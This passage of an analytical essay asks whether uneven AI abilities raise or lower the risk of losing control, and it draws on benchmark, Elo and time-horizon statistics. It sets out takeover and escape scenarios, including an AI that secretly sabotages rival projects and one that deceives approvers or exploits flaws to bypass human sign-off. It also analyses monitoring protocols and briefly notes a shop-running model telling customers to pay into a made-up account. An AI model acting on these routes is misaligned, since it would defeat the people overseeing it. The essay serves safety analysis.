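One of Sotala's scenarios takes this much further. Google begins to follow an AI system's advice on strategy and product launches, and becomes even more powerful. The system gradually nudges the company into more questionable actions, and writes code that is too hard for people to understand. The code secretly sabotages rival AI projects until Google is the dominant power in the world. The system does all this without escaping, because it is good at strategy, influence and programming, and people trust it.

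People could also make the opposite mistake and be too cautious. Visible weaknesses can protect people as well as mislead them. If an assistant regularly makes silly errors, a sensible company will check its work and limit what it can do, which would also help against dangerous behaviour. Weaknesses are most misleading when they are easy to see and the assistant's strong abilities are rarely used. For example, office workers see an assistant fail to book holidays every day, but few of them ever ask it to attack a computer network.

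### Overtaking a human rival

Even when an AI system improves smoothly, its results against people may change faster than its abilities do. Chess is the usual example. In a popular account, engines improved by 50 rating points a year, and a grandmaster who could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer in 2000 would have expected to lose 90 percent ten years later.

The Elo rating system, which chess organisations use to rank players, makes it possible to check this. If the human has a rating of H and the machine has a rating of M, the human's expected score per game is

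E = 1 / (1 + 10^((M − H)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. To expect a score of 90 percent, the human must be about 382 points ahead. To expect only 10 percent, the human must be 382 points behind. The machine therefore has to gain about 763 points, which takes more than 15 years at 50 points a year:

| Years since the start | Human's lead in points | Human's expected score |
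|---|---|---|
| 0 | 382 | 90 percent |
| 5 | 132 | 68 percent |
| 10 | −118 | 34 percent |
| 15 | −368 | 11 percent |

The popular figures are inconsistent, because at the rate of improvement they give, the human would still expect to score about a third of the points after ten years. For the human's expected score to fall from 90 percent to 10 percent in that time, the machine would have to gain about 76 Elo points a year.

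Actual engines improved at a rate in between. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the best engine on a Swedish rating list had 1631 points in 1984. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that the engine Rybka reached 2902 in 2006, the first year the highest machine rating passed the highest human one. That is an average gain of about 58 points a year. At that rate, an engine would go from an expected score of 10 percent to 90 percent in about 13 years. These comparisons are approximate because Elo ratings depend on who plays whom, and the engines and grandmasters mostly played within separate groups.

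Thirteen years isn't very sudden, but it is much shorter than the roughly fifty years chess programs spent in the human range. AI Impacts puts a human beginner at around 800 points, so the 763-point swing is more than a third of the gap between a beginner and the highest rating any human has reached.

People disagree about whether a steady rise in Elo ratings is a sign of steady progress. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, describes some readers' objection that a linear rise in Elo should count as exponential improvement in quality. The same results can be described either way, because every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A machine that gains 50 points a year therefore improves its odds by about a third every year.

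The change is more abrupt if the outcome depends on many games. Suppose a human and a machine play a 25-game match with no draws, and whoever wins more games wins the match. Luck mostly cancels out over that many games, so even a small advantage makes one side the likely winner. If the machine gains 50 points a year, its chance of winning the match rises from 10 percent to 90 percent in about three and a half years. If control over AI depends on people winning most of a long series of encounters, they might lose it fairly quickly even if the AI system's abilities grow steadily.

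If a single escape is enough to cause loss of control, the danger could begin much earlier. A system with a 10 percent chance of escaping on each attempt has about a 93 percent chance of escaping at least once in 25 independent attempts. But if people catch the first attempt, they may prevent further ones.

In all these cases, the odds depend on the difference between the two sides. If people use better tools and gain 40 points a year while AI gains 50, people's chance of winning falls from 90 percent to 10 percent in about 76 years. If AI gains 400 points a year and people don't improve, the same fall takes less than two years. Chess players also start with the same pieces, whereas people who oversee an AI system can start with an advantage equivalent to an extra queen, because they own the computers and write the rules.

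AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* offers a more general reason to expect slow change. It argues that a combination of many narrow skills, each rising gradually through the human range at a different time, probably wouldn't improve much faster than the skills themselves. This is a good point about general performance, where a new skill adds a little to the total. It is less reassuring about a sufficient set, where gaining the last missing ability can make success possible, as gaining enough range did for flights across the Atlantic. AI Impacts also acknowledges that general AI might not follow the pattern of chess, for example if new algorithms or more training data matter more than better hardware.

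### Aims

The usual explanation for why an AI system would try to escape correction, given in Soares's OpenMind story, is that almost any objective is easier to reach if the system keeps running. More money or computers may also help. Carlsmith thinks that suitably strategic and intelligent agents would, by default, have reasons of this kind to gain and keep power.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* emphasises the difference between a system's abilities and its inclinations. A test may show that a system can break into a computer but give little evidence about when it would try, so researchers have to test for abilities and inclinations separately.

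Uneven development is one reason to doubt that an AI system would have these aims. A system might be excellent at hacking but have no lasting goal. It might break into a computer because that seemed the quickest way to finish a task, and then stop. The break-in could do a lot of harm, but the operators could still correct the system. People can also influence what AI systems aim for. Carlsmith points out that people design the training that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution that produced humans.

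This objection will probably become less reassuring over time. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build systems that can plan and act in pursuit of objectives, because such systems would be useful. These systems would have much of what earlier ones lacked to be dangerous. A developer might also give its system the objective it intended, in which case there would be no conflict between them. The risk therefore depends on how often developers give a system the wrong objective without noticing.

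An AI system with misaligned aims might act before it is sure of success. Sotala imagines two systems that could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. Suppose one has a 10 percent chance of success today and would have a 40 percent chance next year, but there is an 80 percent chance that the other will act first and stop it. If it waits, its overall chance is 8 percent, so it does better by acting now. Such a system might also have a more modest aim, such as gaining enough independence to resist a takeover by a stronger AI.

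In one of his scenarios, many weak, misaligned systems reason this way. They attack even though they will probably lose, and cause catastrophic damage before people contain them. Sotala says a system has a "major strategic advantage" if it could cause a global catastrophe that kills at least ten million people, a much lower threshold than complete world domination. People might therefore suffer a disaster from a system that has only part of a sufficient set, and still regain control afterwards.

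Carlsmith's report shows how much has to go wrong for the worst outcome. Each step in his argument depends on the ones before it:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build the kind of powerful, planning AI he describes.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use it.
3. It is much harder to build versions that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build versions that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
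4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and together they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of the whole sequence at about 5 percent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. He describes these estimates as rough and subjective. A long sequence can be improbable even if every step is fairly likely. If each of six steps had a 60 percent chance, given the ones before it, the probability of all six would be less than 5 percent.

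Sotala's approach raises the total instead. If there are five independent routes to disaster and each has a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one is about 23 percent. But the routes to losing control of a misaligned system aren't independent, because they all require misaligned aims. However many ways such a system could escape, the overall probability can't exceed the probability that someone builds one.

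## The case that uneven capabilities make AI less dangerous

Some people argue that a system that is very good at hacking but very bad at long-term planning is less dangerous than one that is fairly good at both, because the first system's poor planning would stop it from making much use of its hacking ability.

### Weak links

An AI system that escaped would have to stay free, and eventually it might have to manage without human cooperation. Even a system that had disabled every army on Earth would need someone to repair the power lines to its computers and replace worn-out chips. Until robots could do this work, the system would depend on people, who could refuse.

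If AI systems need nearly every ability to keep power, then any set of abilities that would be enough includes at least one they acquire late, and the danger doesn't begin until they acquire it.

Reliability may be one of these late abilities. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, describes a paper whose co-authors include the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. The paper proposes that developers measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Low reliability could be a serious obstacle to a secret plan. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has less than a 1 percent chance of completing a 500-step plan in which any mistake would expose it.

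Toner describes an experiment in which Anthropic let an earlier version of its Claude model run a small shop for its employees. Claude chose the stock, set prices and made sales, but it also passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes at a loss, and sometimes told customers to pay into an account it had made up. A system with these faults would have trouble supporting itself after an escape. The experiment illustrates how a weak link can limit an AI system, but it is a weaker guide to what current systems can do, because models have improved a lot since then.

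A system could rely on people, software or other AI systems for the abilities it lacks, but this would make secrecy harder. If it needs 50 human helpers and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. But this assumes that the helpers notice something is wrong. An electrician who installs equipment for an unfamiliar company may have no reason to report anything.

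A weak link may also disappear quickly. If the system with the 500-step plan cuts its error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, its chance of finishing rises from below 1 percent to about 61 percent. Some people argue that robot bodies capable of most manual jobs already exist and lack only good enough software. If so, a software advance could also quickly remove AI's weakness at physical work, which had looked like a problem of engineering and factories.

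I think the weak-link argument is convincing for a system acting alone against people who are watching for it. It is less convincing if the system can pay for help, and weaknesses give little protection once only minor ones remain.

### People and AI together

Unevenness also gives people a reason to stay involved. Toner suggests that "centaurs", or teams of people and AI, may remain valuable for quite a long time because people can do what AI still does badly. She doubts that companies will soon be able to use an AI worker that does everything a remote employee does, at least before AI has transformed much else.

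She thinks this is probably a good sign for AI control, a group of methods that use other AI systems to monitor and restrict a powerful system, on the assumption that it may not do what people want. In the earlier example, a system writes 10,000 lines of code an hour and a careful reviewer can read only 200. If a second AI system picks out the most suspicious 2 percent, the reviewer can read them all. If the second system picks out 90 percent of the harmful lines and the reviewer recognises 80 percent of those, together they catch 72 percent of the harmful lines. A reviewer reading 200 lines at random would see only 2 percent of them.

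But the team depends on the reviewer being able to judge the work. If the code becomes so difficult that the reviewer recognises only 10 percent of the harmful lines, the team catches 9 percent, even though the monitor is as good as before. The company could let the monitor block code by itself, but then it would be relying on one AI system to restrain another.

People can also remain formally in charge while AI increasingly influences their decisions. Toner thinks many people in power may keep their jobs but take more advice from AI, and she asks whether this might systematically change their decisions. She calls her thoughts on these advisers especially tentative. Sotala imagines a gradual takeover of a company, which a human-AI team would do little to prevent if the person approved whatever the AI suggested.

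### Slow contact with the world

In their essay and newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They don't predict that its effects will be small. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that a long chain of events separates a new capability from its effects on society, with many points where people can intervene.

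Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, describes four stages in the development and adoption of AI. Researchers develop a capability, such as a language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Early users then try simple things with it, and finally people and organisations adapt to it. Each stage has its own speed limits. For example, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day.

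Many of the limits on AI's power, such as a hospital's legal liability, are outside the AI system, so Kapoor and Narayanan don't think AI could remove them by improving its own design. They admit that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

*AI is not normal technology* replies that effects that start gradually might not stay gradual. Slow early adoption is consistent with both views.

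The economic argument also applies less well to deliberate harm. In a May 2026 essay in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The same is true of an AI system that acts against its operators, since it doesn't need a hospital to change its procedures before it can break into the hospital's computers. Defenders usually do need organisations to change. A hospital may take months to approve and install better security software, so slow adoption could leave it exposed for longer.

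Kapoor and Narayanan therefore make a separate argument about safety. They think people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that control doesn't seem particularly hard. For misuse, they recommend resilience, which means spreading defences across society instead of relying on a single barrier such as keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands. They note that nuclear non-proliferation has a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium, while AI has no equivalent. Someone could accept their account of slow economic change and still reject their optimism about control.

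### A model of slow experiments

Hendrik Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that even a superintelligent system would have to wait for physical experiments. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, gives drug development as one example. A chemist can have a brilliant idea for a molecule, but making it takes days or weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years.

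Luuk describes a fast catastrophe, one that unfolds within minutes to a couple of weeks, as a chain of conditions:

1. Someone builds a superintelligent system.
2. The system either already has the knowledge it needs to cause a catastrophe or still lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns this knowledge into control over something that could cause a catastrophe.
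5. The knowledge and control together make it able to cause one.
6. It promptly uses this ability to do harm.

He thinks the third condition usually fails when the missing knowledge is about the physical world, and that people can make the fourth fail by requiring independent approval for critical actions. But he says the chain is sufficient for a catastrophe, not necessary. Breaking it rules out this fast route, but slower catastrophes and accidents remain possible.

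To estimate how much intelligence would help, Luuk simulates a researcher searching through hypotheses. There are 100 real ones, some of which lead to progress, and the harder scenarios add 900 that lead nowhere. The researcher can test some hypotheses only after confirming others. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, the researcher picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses would lead to progress, the chance of picking one of them is

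π = β + (1 − β) × r.

Luuk sets β at 0.1 for a regular researcher and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If half the hypotheses are good, the superintelligent researcher succeeds about 1.7 times as often per test. If only one in a hundred is good, it succeeds about 8.3 times as often. As good hypotheses become rarer, the ratio approaches but never exceeds 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1).

He ran each scenario 100 times. A digital test takes one unit of time and a physical test takes 100. These are the average times to make all the progress available:

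| Scenario | Regular researcher | Superintelligent researcher | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no added dead ends | 22 | 12 | 1.8 times |
| Most knowledge already available, many dead ends | 98 | 13 | 7.5 times |
| Digital research | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital research with approval delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical research | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
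| Physical research with approval delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Luuk concludes that a fast takeoff through physical research faces a dilemma. Intelligence helps most when there are many dead ends to avoid, but even a superintelligent researcher has to wait for the tests that matter. If each physical test takes a month, the superintelligent researcher needs about ten months and a regular one a little over seven years. That is slow compared with a takeover in a weekend, but it would still greatly accelerate science and give governments little time to respond.

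### What the model assumes

The ninefold limit comes from the two values of β, which Luuk chose rather than measured. If regular researchers picked the best hypothesis only 0.9 percent of the time, the limit would be 100-fold. Luuk tested this case too, and physical research sped up about 55-fold. The formula shows that this kind of search has a limit, but gives little indication of how high it would be in real science.

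The model also assumes that intelligence can't make a test faster, which Luuk calls its strongest structural commitment. He argues that a new experimental method would itself need testing, but accepts that it could then make later experiments much faster. The simulation leaves this out. Each simulated test also settles only one hypothesis. Luuk says the limit already accounts for more informative experiments, but this isn't convincing, because he derived the limit by assuming one hypothesis per test. Running many experiments at once could also help, though he is right that it wouldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

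A superintelligent system might also learn more from existing data than people have. People who hold this view can point to AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, which found patterns in results scientists already had, though those results took decades of laboratory work to produce. Luuk's own example is the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 but didn't detect until 2012. He concedes that if reasoning alone were enough, control would become the main bottleneck.

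None of this slows down a purely digital attack much. If a digital test takes a minute, the superintelligent researcher in the simulation finishes in about ten minutes. Luuk accepts this exception and says people might have no time to respond to machine-speed financial transfers, for example. He recommends "physics in the loop", meaning that critical digital actions should require something like a physical key or approval from several people.

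In the simulation, approval delays slow the superintelligent researcher by a factor of 4.9 and the regular one by only 1.6, because the superintelligent one loses so little time to anything else. But the simulated researcher can't get around the delays. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether a real system could, by finding a software flaw or deceiving the people who give approval. Luuk replies that the system would have to find a suitable flaw, gain the access needed to exploit it and act before anyone responded. He concedes that if every complex system had such a flaw and a superintelligence would always find it, restricting control would ultimately be futile.

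Another part of his paper supports the rival view. He represents a system's impact as

IKC + KC + C,

where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control, each between 0 and 1. He intends this as a way to keep track of different routes to impact, not as a precise law. A brilliant system with I = 1, K = 0.5 and C = 0.1 scores 0.2. A dull one with I = 0.2, K = 0.5 and C = 0.9 scores about 1.4. On this account, weak intelligence offers little protection if people have already given the system a lot of control.

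### Defences that arrive late

Unevenness is reassuring only if AI lags in abilities a dangerous system would need. It could instead lag in abilities people need for protection. Toner makes this point about AI for safety research and for defence against cyberattacks and biological weapons. It might make sense to wait for better AI before putting much effort into these uses if all abilities improved together. But if progress is uneven, she thinks people should push these uses forward as hard as they can now, so that they end up among AI's strengths.

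Suppose AI becomes an expert hacker in 2027 but can't do good safety research until 2030. People would have to manage expert AI hackers for three years without AI's help on safety research. If early investment brought that help forward to 2028, the gap would shrink to one year, even if nobody slowed AI's progress in hacking. Toner's advice is worth following whether uneven capabilities make AI more or less dangerous, although investment might not help much if safety research is hard for AI because people can't easily check the results.

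### Evidence that could separate the two views

Researchers could test the weak-link argument by having AI systems attempt a full escape in a sealed simulation. The systems would have to break out, obtain money and computers, and stay hidden. Researchers would score each ability separately as well as the whole attempt. If several generations of models reached expert level at hacking and persuasion but still almost never completed the escape, this would support the view that weak links protect people. The evidence would be stronger if the models kept failing even when they could hire simulated helpers and use other AI systems. If that help made most attempts succeed, the missing abilities would offer much less protection than they seem to.

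A similar test could measure how long human oversight remains useful. Researchers could hide sabotage in AI-written work and compare how much of it an AI monitor catches alone and with human help. Toner's hope for centaurs would be more plausible if human help still caught much more of the sabotage as the work became harder.

Kapoor and Narayanan also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion is more important here, because a system that far surpassed every person at it could get people to supply many of the abilities it lacked.

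## Do AI capabilities in fact progress evenly?

An AI system's poor planning protects people from its hacking only until the planning improves, so it matters how uneven AI systems' abilities are and how fast their weaknesses disappear. Models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on others, as if each model had a certain amount of one general ability. This seems at first to conflict with the finding that a single model can be far ahead of people at some things and far behind them at others.

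### Where the word "jagged" comes from

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on management consultants that the researchers first described in 2023. According to a summary by Business Data Solutions, *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), they randomly assigned 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts. Some consultants had to invent a product and plan its launch, in 18 steps. Others had to solve a business problem by comparing a spreadsheet with interviews, a task the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would fail.

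On the product task, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more of the work, were 25.1 percent faster and produced results about 40 percent higher in quality. On the business problem, 84.5 percent of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60 and 70.6 percent in the two groups with GPT-4, an average drop of 19 percentage points.

Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, recalls in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that he and his co-authors invented the term "jagged frontier" to describe how AI can do one task very well and another very badly, even when the two look equally hard to a person. The experiment shows that professionals can fail to notice which kind of task they have. It is weaker evidence of how uneven GPT-4 was, since the researchers deliberately chose one task that GPT-4 would fail at and measured people using AI rather than AI alone.

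The Indian Express credits the related phrase "jagged intelligence" to Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. In a 2024 post, Karpathy contrasted AI with the human brain, saying that many human abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. The newspaper gives the example of a software engineer who told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away. When he asked whether to walk or drive, they told him to walk.

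### One score for many tests

Karpathy's contrast is only half right, because the abilities of AI models are also highly correlated. Researchers usually show this with factor analysis, a method psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. In the AI version described in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), each model takes the place of a person and each *benchmark* (a standard test for AI) that of a test item. The method then separates the variation that the benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one.

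A closely related version, principal component analysis, works as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column so that all the benchmarks have the same average and the same spread.
3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns.
4. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This is the first component.
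5. Work out what share of all the variation in the table it accounts for.

If there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, that share is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

If every pair of four benchmarks has a correlation of 0.9, the first principal component explains 92.5 percent of the variance in standardized scores. It would still explain 25 percent if the benchmarks were uncorrelated, so with only a few tests, a moderate share is weak evidence that the scores are correlated.

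Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a similar idea in its Capabilities Index. The statistical model behind it, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes, gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. The expected score is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point means nothing, but differences between models do.

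A single number predicts a model's scores on individual benchmarks well. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half of the variation in scores. Only one other component stands out from noise, and it barely does. It is high for models that are good at long computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced maths, and the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

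Other studies have found a larger common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) has the largest sample among the recent ones, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports the largest share. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies, by Burnell and others and by Ilić and Gignac:

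| Study | AI models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and others, 2023 | 29 | Three separate factors, the largest with 33 percent of the shared variation |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | One general factor with about 66 percent of the variation |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | One general factor with 75 percent |
| Krakauer | 19 | One general factor with 90 percent |

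By comparison, a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores on intelligence tests. The studies of AI disagree partly because they include different tests. *ADELE technical blog* argues that factor analysis can reveal the structure of intelligence only when the tests cover most aspects of it, and that psychologists took decades to achieve this coverage. *ReLE* (2026), an evaluation of Chinese models in 22 areas, found that a model's performance in one area, such as language, poorly predicted its performance in another, such as reasoning.

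Release dates also inflate the correlations. In a primary school, children with bigger feet know more words, but only because they are older. Similarly, an AI model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at nearly everything. Suppose two abilities both improve by 10 points a year, and each model's score on each ability varies randomly and independently around that trend by about 5 points. The correlation between the two abilities would be about 0.92 among models released evenly over six years, but only 0.25 among models from a single year.

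Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* finds a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that different benchmarks produce. The figure is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types, such as maths and coding. The difference is small, but the paper warns that some of the benchmarks cover models released over many years, which may inflate the correlations.

Krakauer divided his models by period to see whether the common factor was changing. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 percent of the variation in scores among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent for the next six months, and 64 percent after that, when developers began training models to reason at length. He suggests that models are starting to specialise, with some better at long chains of reasoning and others at recalling facts. But the last period contains only four models, so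 few that the common factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. The decline is therefore only weak evidence.

### The same ranking at different levels

A perfect common factor wouldn't show that capabilities progress evenly. In the earlier example, every model's planning score was 30 points below its hacking score. Rescaling the columns would remove that difference, so the analysis would find a single factor that explains all of the variation.

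*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several AI systems. Some systems are better overall than others, but their strengths and weaknesses are mostly in the same areas. Language and knowledge of facts are among their strongest abilities, while planning and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight) are among their weakest.

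The single scale breaks down when people are put on it. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Many AI models do the opposite. No single number can put people above the models on one test and below them on the other. For this reason, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives each model and each group of people four scores. This version predicted scores it hadn't seen much better than a version with one. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports these positions at the end of August 2026:

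| Ability | Best AI models | If recent trends continue |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every group of people, including committees of experts | Already passed |
| Long practical tasks, such as software projects | About level with a skilled generalist | Past a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person but below experts | Level with experts by spring 2027, and past top performers by mid-2028 |

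The fourth score, for older question-and-answer tests, is uninformative because nobody has given those tests to the latest models.

Every model since 2023 has scored above the human groups on the science scale, so the gap between reaching expert level in science and in abstract puzzles is about four years. This contradicts the prediction that AI would reach expert level in everything within a year. However, the science tests mostly reward broad recall. The best model scores 81 percent on one chemistry test, compared with 43 percent for experts, but that doesn't mean it could run a laboratory.

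The positions are also uncertain. Only 6 percent of the table of scores is filled in, so the lab had to add assumptions, for example that a new model in a series is usually better than the last. Even then, four of its ten runs gave a different answer, in which AI is still below the average person at abstract puzzles and will soon pass every group of people at long tasks. The method also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. The lab tried a version in which an AI needs all the abilities a test draws on, but couldn't get a stable answer. The lab's results therefore can't show how much a weak ability holds an AI system back.

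### Two measures of jaggedness

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used a leading theory of human intelligence to choose the ten abilities behind GPT-4's score of 27 and GPT-5's 57. A model earns 10 points for an ability if it matches a well-educated adult:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
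| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Seven of the ten abilities improved, by a total of 30 points, and the other three didn't improve. The standard deviation of the ten scores, which measures how spread out they are, rose from 2.7 to 3.1. By this measure, AI became more uneven as it got better. The true increase in unevenness may be larger, because scores are capped at 10 even when a model far surpasses an educated adult.

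The total also depends on how one combines the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares several kinds of average. An ordinary average lets GPT-5's mathematics score make up for its memory score. A geometric average multiplies the scores, so GPT-5's zero for storing memories would reduce its overall score to zero. That would be too harsh for judging a homework helper, but more accurate for a job that requires remembering what happened last week.

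Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a more direct measure. For each task, they calculate how far a model is above or below the human average, in units of how much people differ from one another:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation.

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z-scores, which are capped at 3 in either direction so that one extreme result can't dominate. It is zero if the model is equally far ahead of people at everything, or equally far behind.

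As an illustration, the paper compares two Google models on a maths contest and on the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above people at maths and 1.02 below them at the puzzles, so its index was 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored above people on both, by 2.29 at maths and 0.47 at the puzzles, so its index was lower, at 0.91.

Morris and colleagues don't claim that two tasks can settle the question. The tests' maximum scores are also a problem. The maths contest has only 15 questions, so no model can score above 2.50, and Gemini 3 Pro was already close. Nearly all of the remaining improvement had to come from the puzzles, so the index was bound to fall as the models got better. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of about 0.47, even if its real abilities in the two areas were very different.

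### How long a task AI can do

METR avoids some of these ceilings by measuring the length of tasks that a model can complete. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person takes to do it, and a model's 50 percent *time horizon* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often works much faster than the person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works alone for two hours.

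To find the horizon, METR gives a model many tasks of different lengths and fits the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t / h))).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and β is how quickly tasks get harder as they get longer. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete 65 percent of one-hour tasks and 35 percent of four-hour tasks.

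In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the researchers applied this method to nine existing benchmarks and used a separate one for self-driving cars. They found these differences as of early 2025:

| Kind of task | Horizon | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer by clicking and typing | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
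| Driving a Tesla | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

If two abilities improve at the same rate, the number of months between them is

lag = log₂(ratio of the horizons) × doubling time.

A fifty-fold difference is only 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use was about 23 months behind software, which agrees with METR's estimate of about two years. Driving keeps falling further behind because it improves more slowly. It takes 20 months to double, and in that time an ability that doubles every four months grows 32-fold.

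METR couldn't produce a sensible horizon for questions about videos, because long videos weren't much harder than short ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67 percent for videos of half an hour to an hour. Performance can also vary greatly among software tasks of the same length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50 percent average therefore mostly reflects that GPT-5 could do some tasks and not others, rather than that it was unreliable at each one.

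METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Its tasks are also cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and a definite way to check the answer. The people timed on them, much like new employees, have no background knowledge of the project. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. It has almost no evidence about the main skills in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

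### Results from 2026

Recent results differ widely between tasks. By September 2026, leading models scored almost perfectly on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test meant to favour human experts. But according to TinyFish's (2026) account of the same report, a top model read ordinary clock faces correctly only 50.1 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for people.

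The clock problem was hard to fix even with special training. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* reports that models trained on 5,000 artificial pictures of clocks got better at reading familiar designs, but not clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. Clock reading matters little in itself, but the result shows that developers can't always remove a weakness by adding training examples.

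Computer use improved much faster. People complete about 72 percent of the simple computer tasks in the OSWorld test. The best AI score rose from 12 to 66 percent in about a year, according to TinyFish, and by August 2026 Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 at 86 percent and a specialised system at 90.2 percent. METR had mentioned that three-quarters of the failures OSWorld's developers examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks, so fixing that one weak skill may have helped a lot.

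Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* reports that the original OSWorld tasks took people a median of about two minutes. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a harder test with 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. *OSWorld2.0* reports that when the test came out in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 20.6 percent of the tasks. It met 54.8 percent of the individual requirements, so it often did much of a task without finishing it.

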